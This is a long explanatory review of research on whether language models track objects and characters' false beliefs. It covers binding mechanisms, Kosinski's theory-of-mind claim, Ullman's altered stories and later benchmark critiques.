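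Comparing probabilities can also produce misleading scores. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) describes an entity-tracking test on which untrained models scored about 42%, far above chance, because the scoring favoured answers of certain lengths and frequencies. Those models also did best on the items with the most changes, where a model that was really tracking entities would do worst. The Pythia results look more reliable, since the smallest model scored close to chance and accuracy fell as the stories became more complex.

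### Why the two tasks give different answers

A Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched people on the stories, while GPT-3, which is more than 400 times as large, failed on the boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the difference to the box task, which they compare to executing a program. They think extra training on code may help more with such procedures than with tracking entities in ordinary prose.

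The box task also requires more tracking than the story questions. In the box example above, the contents of Box 1 depend on the starting description and two later sentences. The stories ask about one object, and in the published examples, the last sentence that puts the object somewhere always names the right place. A model can answer by finding that sentence, without keeping track of the whole room. Replacing "postcard" with "pothlard" would not expose this shortcut. At the simplest level, one of the published wrong answers names a drawer that the story has not mentioned. A model choosing between two continuations also needs only a weak preference for the right one, while the box task requires a complete and exact list.

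The comparison with people also needs care, because a transformer can use every earlier token when it answers, whereas the participants were reading under time pressure. Kim and Schuster did not formally test people on the boxes, but said they had no trouble with the task themselves when they could look back at the text. The story results show that large models outperform hurried readers, but do not establish superhuman comprehension.

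Neither line of work shows what models can learn from prose alone. GPT-3's failure suggests that training on a great deal of ordinary text does not teach a model to track long sequences of updates, at least not in a way that two worked examples can elicit. Pythia's success shows that 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language are enough for short stories, but both Pythia and OLMo 2 had some code in their training data. A cleaner test would train otherwise identical models with and without code and test them on both tasks. Kim and colleagues cite one similar experiment, by Muennighoff and others, in which adding code to the pretraining data improved performance on a set of simple artificial reasoning tasks.

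Even if code is necessary, entity tracking could still be a byproduct of next-token prediction, because code is also human-written text that models learn by predicting the next token. A need for code would, however, limit the claim that stories and conversations are sufficient. Predictions that depend on tracking may also be much more common in code, which would make a model more likely to learn a general method.

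### How a transformer connects an object with its place

A model that has read about a key in Box 1 and a book in Box 3 must represent which object is in which box, as well as the four separate items. This is called the binding problem. The pairings are new in each text, so the model cannot have stored them in its parameters during training.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found one solution in all sufficiently large models from the Pythia and LLaMA families. The network adds a kind of label to its internal activity for each item, and items that belong together get matching labels. In one experiment, a text said Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When the researchers swapped the labels on the two countries, the model gave each person the other's city. Its accuracy dropped from about 99% to nearly zero,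 while making the same kind of change with random vectors had almost no effect.

These labels partly record an item's position in a list, and position becomes unreliable as the list grows. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) report in *Mixing Mechanisms* that with 20 groups of items, position explained only about 20% of one model's behaviour for groups in the middle. The models compensated by also using the words themselves and direct pointers to the answer.

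Linking two people to their actions at once can be harder. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which one word ("food") belongs to both actions. Open-weight models answered questions about these sentences at near-chance accuracy, but the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer correctly.

When objects move, the network has to change the bindings. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that the models it examined do this by updating a table like the one above after every sentence. At the end of a box text, probes could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question was about, but probes for the locations of all the objects stayed below 30%. The models apparently gathered the relevant facts from the whole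 text at once, after the question appeared.

This method can fail when two boxes contain objects with the same name. In the example, "Remove the jar from Box 2" attaches a removal mark to the jar, but the mark that affects the answer doesn't specify the box. If Box 3 also contained a jar, the model might leave it out when listing that box's contents. Tang and colleagues predicted this error from the mechanism, then found it in 56% of such cases for a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and 27% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The original box task could not reveal the problem because it never used the same object name twice.

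A transformer processes text in successive layers, and the number of layers also limits how many dependent changes it can follow. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chain of *n* changes requires at least log₂(*n* + 1) layers, rounded up, if each layer can link only directly connected states. Seven changes therefore need at least three layers. Large models have dozens, so this limit alone cannot explain why they fail on the boxes.

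Gathering facts on demand could help with false beliefs. A system that overwrote the wine's location after each move would no longer have a record of the garage when asked about David. A transformer can still access its activity for the earlier sentences, so both locations remain available. It then has to select the one that fits what David saw, a step that researchers have since traced inside some networks.

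## The claim of 2023 that theory of mind had emerged

In 2022, the evidence suggested that language models could follow an object through a short story but not a character's belief about it. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on stories generated by a rule-based program. In one, Nathan leaves the garden while a banana is in a basket, and Noah then moves the banana to a suitcase. Every question offered the object's original and final locations as answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3 was 90–100% accurate when asked where the object really was or where it had been at the start, but only 55–60% accurate when asked where a character would look or where one character thought another would look.

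Adding more than four worked examples to the prompt helped little. With four examples, GPT-3 seemed to default to the object's latest location, which is right only if the character saw the move. On a separate multiple-choice test about everyday social situations, it scored 55%, more than 30 percentage points below people. One question describes Aubrey earning money by babysitting Tracy's children and asks what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want.

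Sap and colleagues suspected that the training text was partly to blame. Writers leave out what their readers already know, and they say more about the main character's thoughts than about anyone else's. Text also doesn't record the words its writer decided against. Someone who asks where Taylor lives and hears "somewhere in the U.S." can infer that the speaker doesn't know or doesn't want to say, because a more precise answer was possible. The text a model learns from includes only the answer the speaker gave. Since larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than small ones, Sap and colleagues doubted that size alone would solve the problem.

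### What GPT-3's probabilities left unexplained

Trott and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their 192 passages. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 chose the right place in 74.5% of them, and its log-odds shifted in the right direction when the character saw the object move.

The 613 people in the comparison scored 82.7%, but that figure depends on whom the researchers counted. They had recruited 1,156 people and excluded 513 who failed check questions about where the object really was at the start and end of the story. With nobody excluded, accuracy was 55.8%. When the researchers dropped only the answers that named neither place, it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Most of the wrong answers to the check questions also named neither place, which suggests that those participants weren't paying attention. GPT-3 therefore scored below attentive readers but above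 the full group of participants.

The researchers also wanted to know whether language statistics could fully explain how people answered. They treated GPT-3's log-odds as a measure of what can be predicted from patterns in language, and proceeded in two steps:

1. They fitted a statistical model that predicted whether a participant would name the starting place. Its inputs were GPT-3's log-odds for the passage, the wording of the last sentence, and the order in which the places appeared.
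2. They added one more input, whether the character had seen the object move, and checked whether the predictions improved.

Suppose GPT-3 gives two passages the same log-odds, but the character sees the move in only one of them. If people relied only on patterns that GPT-3 had also learned, they should name the starting place equally often in both, other things being equal. The second step would then not improve the fit, but it did so substantially (χ² = 30.4 with one degree of freedom, *p* < 0.001). What the character had seen affected people's answers in a way that GPT-3's probabilities did not capture.

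Trott and colleagues concluded that language exposure could account for some of people's sensitivity to false beliefs, but that people also draw on something else, such as an innate capacity or experience beyond language. They acknowledge that the second conclusion depends on how well GPT-3 had learned the relevant statistics. A better language model might account for more of people's sensitivity.

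### Forty stories about mistaken people

In February 2023, Kosinski released the first version of the study that made the subject widely known. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. Half were unexpected-transfer tasks, like the ones about Maxi's chocolate and David's wine. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away.

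The other half were unexpected-contents tasks, in which a container has a misleading label. One story describes a bag that is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it, although its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She can't see what is inside, and she reads the label. The model then had to continue three different sentences, each presented separately after the story:

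| What the sentence tests | Sentence to continue | Right word | Probability from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real contents | Sam opens the bag, looks inside and can see that it is full of … | popcorn | 100% |
| Sam's belief | She believes that the bag is full of … | chocolate | 99% |
| A consequence of her belief | She is delighted to have found the bag, because she loves eating … | chocolate | 82% |

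Each task also had a reversed version, in this case a bag of chocolate with a "popcorn" label. A model got credit for a task only if it continued all six sentences correctly.

In the revised version of March 2023, Kosinski reported that GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved almost none of the tasks. The first large GPT-3 model, davinci-001, solved about 40%, davinci-002 70%, davinci-003 (also called GPT-3.5) 90%, and the newly released GPT-4 95%. He concluded that an ability like theory of mind had probably emerged spontaneously, as a byproduct of the models' improving language skills.

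He also recorded how the probabilities changed as a story unfolded. After the first sentence about the popcorn, GPT-3.5 rated "popcorn" more likely than "chocolate" as the thing Sam loves eating. The two words became equally likely once the story had mentioned the label and Sam's unfamiliarity with the bag. "Chocolate" rose to about 80% when the story added that she couldn't see inside. We would expect these changes from a system that tracks Sam's belief, but phrases such as "cannot see" could also produce them by association.

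To rule out an explanation based on word counts, Kosinski shuffled the words of each of these two example stories 10,000 times. GPT-3.5 then gave the right set of answers for only 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories, no better than guessing. Its answers therefore depended on more than which words appeared. But shuffling also destroys phrases and word order, so this test can't rule out shortcuts based on them.

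### A rule that solves every task

The first version had no true-belief controls, which was a more serious weakness. The character held a false belief in every task and in its reversal, so a model could get full credit by following the rule "name the real contents when asked about the contents, and the other thing when asked about the character". The cat story even states that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

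Kosinski did carry out one relevant check, but only on one story. He extended the cat story so that Mark also moved the cat while John was watching. The probability that John would look in the basket fell from 80% to 10%, which the rule can't explain.

Comparing Kosinski's results with those of Trott and colleagues suggests that the missing controls mattered. Both studies tested davinci-002. In the study by Trott and colleagues, it was right on 74.5% of the passages, half of which involved true beliefs. If it had been equally accurate on each of the six sentences in Kosinski's tasks, and its errors had been independent, it would have completed all six correctly in about 17% of the tasks (0.745⁶). It did so in 70%. Kosinski's tasks were probably easier for the model, but differences in the stories other than the missing controls may also have contributed.

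### The published version

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2024, with a much stricter test. Kosinski added three closely matched true-belief controls to every false-belief story. With reversed versions of all four scenarios, each task now had eight scenarios and 16 prompts, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to receive credit.

Davinci-003 now solved only 20% of the 40 tasks, as did ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, released in March 2023. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski described as the level of six-year-old children.

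Strict scoring turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in the final score. If a model has probability *p* of answering each prompt correctly, and the prompts are independent, then

probability of solving the task = *p*¹⁶

| Accuracy on each prompt | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two words) | About 1 in 65,000 |
| 90% | 19% |
| 98% | 72% |

The gap between davinci-003 and GPT-4 could therefore reflect accuracies of roughly 90% and 98% on single prompts. Even 20% is far above chance, and a model that always predicted a false belief would have scored zero.

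This calculation is only an illustration. Prompts about the same story share much of their wording, so a model that misreads the story may get several of them wrong together. Kosinski had also corrected the stories in response to reviewers. On the revised false-belief stories and their reversals, without the true-belief controls, davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks, compared with 90% of the originals. Nearly half of its total drop therefore came before the controls were included in the score.

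Kosinski attributed the rest of the fall to the controls, but stricter scoring may fully explain it. To count as solved, a task needed four correct answers for the 60% figure and 16 for the final figure. If errors were independent and equally frequent throughout, the stricter requirement would reduce 60% to 0.6⁴, or about 13%, which is lower than the 20% that davinci-003 achieved. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model was especially bad at true beliefs.

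The comparison with children is also loose. In the February version, Kosinski equated solving 43% of the tasks with the level of five-year-olds. In March, after changing his source for the children's results, he equated the same score with the level of three-and-a-half-year-olds. The later versions used the pooled results of Wellman and colleagues, in which children reached about 75% before they turned five. Those results also measure how often children answered individual questions correctly, while GPT-4 had to answer 16 in a row correctly.

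### Kosinski's dilemma

According to Kosinski, the first results meant either that the models had developed theory of mind or that they had solved the tasks by using patterns in language that even the psychologists who designed the tests had not noticed. In the second case, he argued, researchers would have to reconsider decades of work with children, because children might also be passing the tests without theory of mind.

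Many researchers took the claim seriously, but few considered it settled. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review of the field, calls the either/or conclusion controversial. It also notes that Bubeck and colleagues had gone further in 2023, crediting GPT-4 with "a very advanced theory of mind".

The dilemma omits the possibility that the same test is valid for people but not for language models. Whether a test measures an ability depends partly on how else the test-taker could pass it. A four-year-old hasn't read hundreds of billions of words, so an obscure regularity in written stories could plausibly explain a model's success but not a child's. Psychologists could then keep their conclusions about children without accepting the same conclusion about GPT-4, though they would still have to explain how the model passed.

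In the published version, Kosinski considered several explanations and thought more than one might be partly right. A model could have memorised the endings of similar stories, although it would still have to adapt them to the controls and reversals. He also argued that exposure to such stories was part of his hypothesis.

He cited the almost perfect correlation (R = 0.98) between the 11 models' scores on the two types of task as evidence for a single underlying ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because several models solved nothing of either type while GPT-4 did well on both, and any general improvement in reading comprehension could produce a similar correlation.

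Kosinski also defended the idea that a machine could have theory of mind. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a person in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding a word. Kosinski agreed that this person understands nothing, but compared the person to a single neuron. If someone replaced every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room that did the same job, he argued, the whole brain would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind. He concluded that the ability must appear somewhere between one neuron and a complete replica. His argument is a reason not to rule machines out in advance, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4 has theory of mind, and Kosinski left that question to the reader.

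The claim that the ability was a byproduct needs separate evidence. Kosinski inferred it from the lack of any sign that developers had deliberately built the ability in. Pang and colleagues, however, thought the sudden improvement in newer models probably reflected explicit training or engineering for such tasks. Both inferences are weak because the developer has disclosed so little about the training. According to outside estimates, the three davinci models were all about the same size, so size can't explain the rise from 40% to 90%. The high-scoring versions had also been through instruction tuning.

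Pang and colleagues suggested a way to look for signs of such training. If a model has learned the usual pattern of a false-belief story, it should still predict a false belief when a small change, such as a transparent container, lets the character see the truth. Critics had already begun trying such changes in 2023.

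## The rebuttals: small changes that break the answers

Kosinski's claim drew a reply within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023) took the two example stories that GPT-3.5 had continued correctly and wrote eight altered versions, each with a detail changed so that the old answer was no longer right. He measured the model's probabilities as Kosinski had, using two test sentences per story. GPT-3.5 still favoured the old answer in 15 of the 16 sentences.

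### Eight altered stories

In the original bag story, Sam reads the "chocolate" label on an opaque bag of popcorn. The table lists the probability of "popcorn", followed by the probability of "chocolate".

| Version of the story | "She believes that the bag is full of …" | "She loves eating …" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% / 99% | 14% / 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 0% / 95% | 58% / 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 0% / 98% | 15% / 78% |
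| A friend has told her it holds popcorn | 2% / 97% | 13% / 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 10% / 87% | 35% / 63% |

With the transparent bag, Sam can see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as what she believed was in the bag. Its answer about what she loves eating did switch to "popcorn", which is inconsistent with the first answer. Ullman originally reported that both answers were wrong, but he later found that an extra space in his prompt had raised "chocolate" from 36% to 53% in the second. If a stray space can change which word is more likely, a probability near 50% on a single story means very little, though the 95% is harder to dismiss.

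When Sam can't read, she has no way of knowing what is in the bag, so neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate" is the right answer. The model's mistake is its near-certainty about "chocolate". In the third alteration, the friend tells Sam to ignore the label, and the story states that Sam believes her friend. Ullman thought it simpler to conclude that irrelevant details were swaying the model than to imagine that Sam later changed her mind. He devised the last alteration after noticing, while trying different versions, that the label had a particularly strong effect when Sam read it at the end of the story. This alteration is also the oddest of the four, because in the second test sentence Sam is delighted to have "found" a bag that she packed herself.

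In the other story, Mark moves the cat from a basket to a box while John is out. For this story, the table gives the probability of the cat's real location first and its original location second. Ullman reported only the second figure for the unaltered version.

| Version of the story | Where John thinks the cat is | Where John will look |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – / 98% | – / 98% |
| The containers are a glass chest and a transparent box | 0% / 94% | 2% / 90% |
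| The cat sits *on* the containers, not in them | 0% / 97% | 25% / 74% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 0% / 97% | 3% / 94% |
| Both men return, and the question is about Mark | 1% / 99% | 43% / 54% |

In the first two alterations, John can see the cat as soon as he comes in. The model made the same error with the transparent containers when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room, and again with opaque containers when the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

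All four versions keep the original's closing sentence, which says the returning characters don't know what happened while they were away. That sentence is confusing in the phone version, where John has just learned of Mark's plan. But it is a poor explanation for the wrong answers about Mark, who moved the cat himself. Ullman considered the version that asks about Mark the simplest, since Mark's beliefs are no harder to work out than John's.

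### How much one failure should count

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. Suppose someone claims that a machine has learned to multiply, and it answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261. Reporting a success rate of over 99% would be misleading. The failure suggests that the machine memorised answers, because a general method would also work on larger numbers.

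A hypothetical example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs gets 98% of ordinary false-belief stories right, and a model that relies on a shortcut gets 95%. Twenty correct answers in a row then favour belief tracking by only (0.98 ÷ 0.95)²⁰, or about 1.9 to 1, because either model would usually pass an ordinary story. If the first model fails 2% of altered stories and the second fails 90%, a single failure on an altered story favours the shortcut by 0.90 ÷ 0.02, or 45 to 1, which outweighs the 20 successes.

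But the alteration might be confusing enough that even a model that tracks beliefs fails 40% of the time. The same failure then favours the shortcut by only 0.90 ÷ 0.40, or 2.25 to 1, and the 20 successes nearly cancel it out. A failure is strong evidence only if a system with the ability would rarely make the same mistake. Plenty of people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Ullman assumed his changes were trivial and did not test people on them.

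He also presented a selection of the cases he had tried, so his results don't show how often GPT-3.5 failed in general. He chose not to supply a program for generating more variations, because developers could train a model on the program's output until the model passed without learning the general principle.

### Fifteen models and six sets of questions

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on hints from his owner. The researchers wrote up to four alterations of each of Kosinski's 40 stories, following Ullman's examples, and added true-belief versions of the stories about misleading labels. The dataset, Adv-CSFB, has 183 examples. They also tested 15 models on five other datasets and compared the scores with a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

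| Dataset | What the questions are about | Best model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle COPA | The feelings and motives of moving shapes | 96% | 52% |
| SocialIQa | Motives and reactions in everyday situations | 79% | 36% |
| ToMi | Moved objects, including true beliefs and beliefs about beliefs | 70% | 56% |
| Epistemic reasoning | What follows from sentences like "John knows that Ann thinks …" | 63% | 63% |
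| FauxPas-EAI | Tactless remarks, with credit only if all four answers about a story are right | 27% | 30% |

No model did well on everything. Scores tended to be higher on older datasets, either because the newer ones were harder or because the models had more opportunity to train on the older ones.

On the moved-object stories in Adv-CSFB, GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time with Kosinski's originals and 83.3% when somebody told the character about the move. It scored 68.8% on questions about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, and also when the objects were placed on the containers instead of in them. The older davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two changes, respectively.

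Davinci-002 did not necessarily understand transparency better. In nearly all the altered stories, the right answer is the object's real location, so a model that tends to name that location, whatever the character believes, will do well on them. Kosinski's first test had the reverse flaw.

### Shortcuts that fit the errors

An example from Shapira and colleagues shows how a familiar plot can mislead a model. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not witnessed the move. It gave the same answer to a version in which she leaves, where that answer is correct. Its explanation fits the Sally–Anne story, which presumably appeared many times in its training data.

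Other shortcuts could produce some of the same errors:

- **Copying the label.** A model that repeats whatever the label says gets Kosinski's original bag story right and all four of Ullman's alterations wrong.
- **Recency.** Shapira and colleagues suggest that models do well on true-belief stories about labelled containers because the right word is usually the last one mentioned. This cannot explain the transparent bag. "Popcorn" comes last in that story, and GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate".
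- **A preference for surprises.** A story in which someone sees a cat on a box and then looks for it there is dull, so a model trained on human writing may expect the character to be mistaken.
- **Treating every detail as relevant.** Instruction tuning rewards cooperative answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that it leads models to assume that the label must matter, even when the character can't read it.

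The preference for surprises is a problem for any test based on next-word probabilities. A writer who describes a misleading label at length is usually setting up a misunderstanding. So a model that gives "chocolate" a high probability may be right about how such texts continue but wrong about what Sam would believe if the scene were real.

No single shortcut explains all the results. GPT-3.5 changed its answer when Kosinski had Mark move the cat again in front of John, so it was not just following the Sally–Anne plot. Its answers seem to have depended partly on what the character saw, but the familiar plot or the label could easily override this.

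### Whether the models had read the test

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis explained the high scores more directly. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023), in *How Not to Test GPT-3*, quotes their view that the model had almost certainly come across descriptions of the experiment many times in its training text. The Sally–Anne test is decades old, and many papers, textbooks and web pages describe it along with the correct answer. Kosinski's stories were new, so the model could not have memorised their wording, but it could have learned the pattern from these descriptions and filled in the new names and objects.

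This explanation fits the models' success on the original tasks and failure on the altered ones, but it is difficult to check. Shapira and colleagues tried to check it with SocialIQa, which has a second set of test questions that its creators keep secret. They drew 11 samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference between the sets in the scores of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. This is some evidence that the models had not memorised the answers, although Shapira and colleagues called the result inconclusive, and it doesn't show how well the models knew the Sally–Anne plot. They concluded that nobody could test Kosinski's claim of spontaneous emergence without access to the training data.

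Exposure to a test does not guarantee a good score, either. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included test data from BIG-bench, the collection that contains the epistemic reasoning questions. GPT-4 still got 43% of them right, 20 points below the baseline.

### A search for difficult stories

Ullman wrote his alterations by hand. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that generates new stories and searches for ones that are difficult for a model. On the resulting test sets, accuracy was as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

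These figures can't be compared with ordinary test scores because the program searched for stories that GPT-4o would get wrong. The results show that such stories exist and that a program can find them, but not how often GPT-4o would fail on stories that people write.

The study attributes the failures partly to poor tracking of the physical situation, so the models may be failing at entity tracking before they have to reason about beliefs. It also argues that ordinary text contains little that requires theory of mind, whereas children live in social settings that reward it. Kosinski had argued that human writing is full of characters with conflicting beliefs. Both claims could be true, because a novel may mention beliefs on every page and still contain few words that a reader could predict only by working out who knows what.

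Training on the researchers' generated stories raised scores on well-known theory-of-mind tests by up to 29 percentage points. A high score may therefore come from targeted training rather than general pretraining.

### Supplying the missing inference

To predict what Sam believes about a transparent bag, a reader has to infer that people can see through transparent things, that someone who reads a label is looking at the container, and that someone who looks at popcorn recognises it. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added these inferences to the text one at a time to find out which one the models were missing. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a "jam" label and is delighted. The model then has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

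They used 14 such scenarios and sampled 20 answers to each prompt. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They ran the last two versions in the table later, as controls, when the GPT-3.5 model was no longer available.

| What the text says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
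| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

GPT-4's score rose from 20% to 90% when the text stated that Anna recognised the contents. The controls rule out some simpler explanations. The version about recognising the label raised the score only to 27%, although it is just as long and puts the same distance between the label and the question. The version about visualising, which also refers to Anna's mind, raised it to 56%. A model that only copied the label or followed the usual plot would have kept answering "jam" in every version.

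In 2024, Pi and colleagues suggested that the models might lack general common sense rather than the ability to represent mental states. Their results are hard to attribute to a lack of physical common sense, because explaining what "transparent" means did not help at all. The step that mattered was from seeing something to knowing what it is. In the version published in 2025, Pi and colleagues called such inferences "arguably crucial parts of a Theory of Mind" and concluded that the models were doing something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than what people do.

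The later conclusion is better supported. The sentence that worked states what Anna knows, which is most of what the model has to work out in a belief test. When told what she knew, GPT-4 could predict her preferences despite a misleading label, but it often failed to infer this knowledge from what she could see.

### People also make mistakes on altered stories

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and others, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, a review by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, reports that the people also did worse on alterations like the transparent bag, although still significantly better than the models. This weakens the assumption behind Ullman's original argument.

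Hu, Sosa and Ullman say that an altered story can make the task harder without testing belief, because it is longer, contains more facts to combine, and may depend on knowledge of materials. The wording can also mislead. In one of the stories used by Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive contains audio files "yet, confusingly" has a label saying it contains video. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, but a reader who has seen the word "confusingly" may still expect her to be confused.

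Turning a scene into text causes part of the problem. A child who watches a puppet show can ignore the label on a box, but a reader assumes that the writer mentioned it for a reason. If a story adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, the reader may conclude that she has to rely on the label. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore recommend testing people on the same stories and adding controls for each extra demand.

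### The exchange in *PNAS* and the newer models

In July 2025, *PNAS* published the letter by Pang and colleagues about Kosinski's study. They proposed a test with a transparent container, inspired by an experiment on whether chimpanzees can use their own experience with goggles to infer what a competitor sees. They reported no data, and Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

Ullman had already run this test in 2023, as had Shapira and colleagues, and the models failed it. Pang and colleagues would take such a failure as a sign of explicit training, but Pi and colleagues show that a missing inference can cause the same error, and some people make it too. Pang and colleagues also suggested using stories whose whole structure differs from anything in the published literature. That would be more informative, because a model could not pass by adapting a familiar plot. Pang and colleagues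 did not rule out that language models could have a genuine theory of mind.

The results on Ullman's alterations described here come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and older models, which are long out of date. They show that high scores on Kosinski's first stories were not enough to establish theory of mind in those models. We can't use these results to predict how the strongest models of late 2026 would answer.

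Newer evidence from other tests is mixed. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 11,117 multiple-choice questions from nine theory-of-mind datasets. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 70.9%, slightly below the 71.6% of a GPT-3.5 model from 2023. On ToMi, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 70.9% and the older model 72.4%, though GPT-5.6-Luna did better on questions about beliefs about beliefs (64.9% against 55.8%). These results show that a newer model is not automatically better at these questions. They do not establish the limit of what current systems can do, because the study left out the strongest models available by then and required models to return only the label of an option.

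Success on Ullman's own stories would now be hard to interpret, because they have been public since February 2023. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call this problem "training away". A developer may add each published failure to a model's training data, much as someone might add 213 × 261 to a machine's table of memorised products without making it able to multiply. The researchers recommend using openly available models that nobody updates after the test appears.

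### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean that a model attributes the same mental state to someone as a person would after seeing the same action, which is a question about behaviour. It can also mean that the model uses the same process as a person to reach its answer, which is a question about computation. Most studies that credit models with theory of mind show that the answers match, while most that deny it use altered stories to argue that the process is different, so both sides can be right.

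The review favours the second question and illustrates the difference with the mirror test. An animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching its own forehead counts as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would have to conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children. Ullman had given the same answer to Kosinski's dilemma in 2023. He argued that people judge others partly by the process behind their behaviour, which is why it isn't rude to ignore a recorded message that wishes you a nice day.

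Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, also define theory of mind by its computation. They object that existing benchmarks do not test for a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and designed an evaluation that does. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* argues more generally that any benchmark should come with an explicit justification for why its tasks measure the intended ability.

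Psychologists disagree about what computation people use to understand other minds, so it is difficult to check whether a language model's computation matches it. In one theory, people have a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and reason backwards from an action to its causes. In others, people simulate what they would do themselves, or go directly from visible cues to a judgement. A language model that doesn't match one of these theories might match another.

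Humanlike reasoning may also be the wrong test of whether pretraining produces theory of mind. A pocket calculator doesn't multiply as people do, but its general method works on numbers nobody has tried before. A language model could likewise track beliefs differently from any human. Ullman's objection would still apply if the model's method worked only on familiar plots, but not merely because the method differed from ours.

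## Emotions, hints and norms: social knowledge beyond belief tests

Someone could track Sally's false belief perfectly and still not realise that she will be upset to find her marble gone. Belief tests leave out much of what people know about each other:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What a reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Nobody comes to Ravi's party | He is disappointed |
| Indirect requests | "It's cold in here", said beside an open window | The speaker wants somebody to close it |
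| Irony | "Lovely weather", said in a storm | The speaker means the opposite |
| Social blunders | A guest mocks a picture that her host painted | She didn't know who painted it, and the host is hurt |
| Norms | Someone sings during a job interview | Most people would find this inappropriate |
| Usual wants | Someone misses the last bus | She wants another way home |

Some of these also involve beliefs. The guest's remark is a blunder rather than an insult only because she doesn't know about the painter. But passing a belief test is only weak evidence of the rest, since even people who do well on one theory-of-mind test don't necessarily do well on another.

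### Six experiments with human baselines

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, gave people and several versions of GPT-3 six tests, together called EPITOME. One test used the stories about moved objects, such as David's wine. The table shows accuracy on the other five, one of which had two versions. The tuned model is text-davinci-002, and the base model is the largest of the original GPT-3 series.

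| Test | People | Tuned GPT-3 | Base GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following beliefs about beliefs, up to seven levels deep | 84% | 73% | 65% |
| Explaining unstated feelings in a Hemingway story | 46% | 62% | – |
| Explaining why a character said something untrue | 86% | 83% | 75% |
| Judging whether a remark is a request | 63% | 50% | 47% |
| Interpreting "some", given what the speaker has seen | 59% | 25% | 50% |
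| Interpreting a number, given what the speaker has seen | 73% | 45% | 49% |

The models did best at explaining white lies, sarcasm and other remarks that characters don't mean literally. The raters, who didn't know that models had written some of the answers, scored the tuned model about as highly as people. The base model scored 75%, which suggests that pretraining provides much of this ability. However, the prompt stated that the remark was untrue, so the models only had to explain why the character made it.

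The Hemingway story describes a couple breaking up and leaves their feelings for the reader to infer. GPT-3's higher score seems to reflect careful reading, since people who also answered every ordinary comprehension question correctly scored at least as high on average. A check found no sign of the test in the training data, but the data may have included literary criticism that states what the couple feel.

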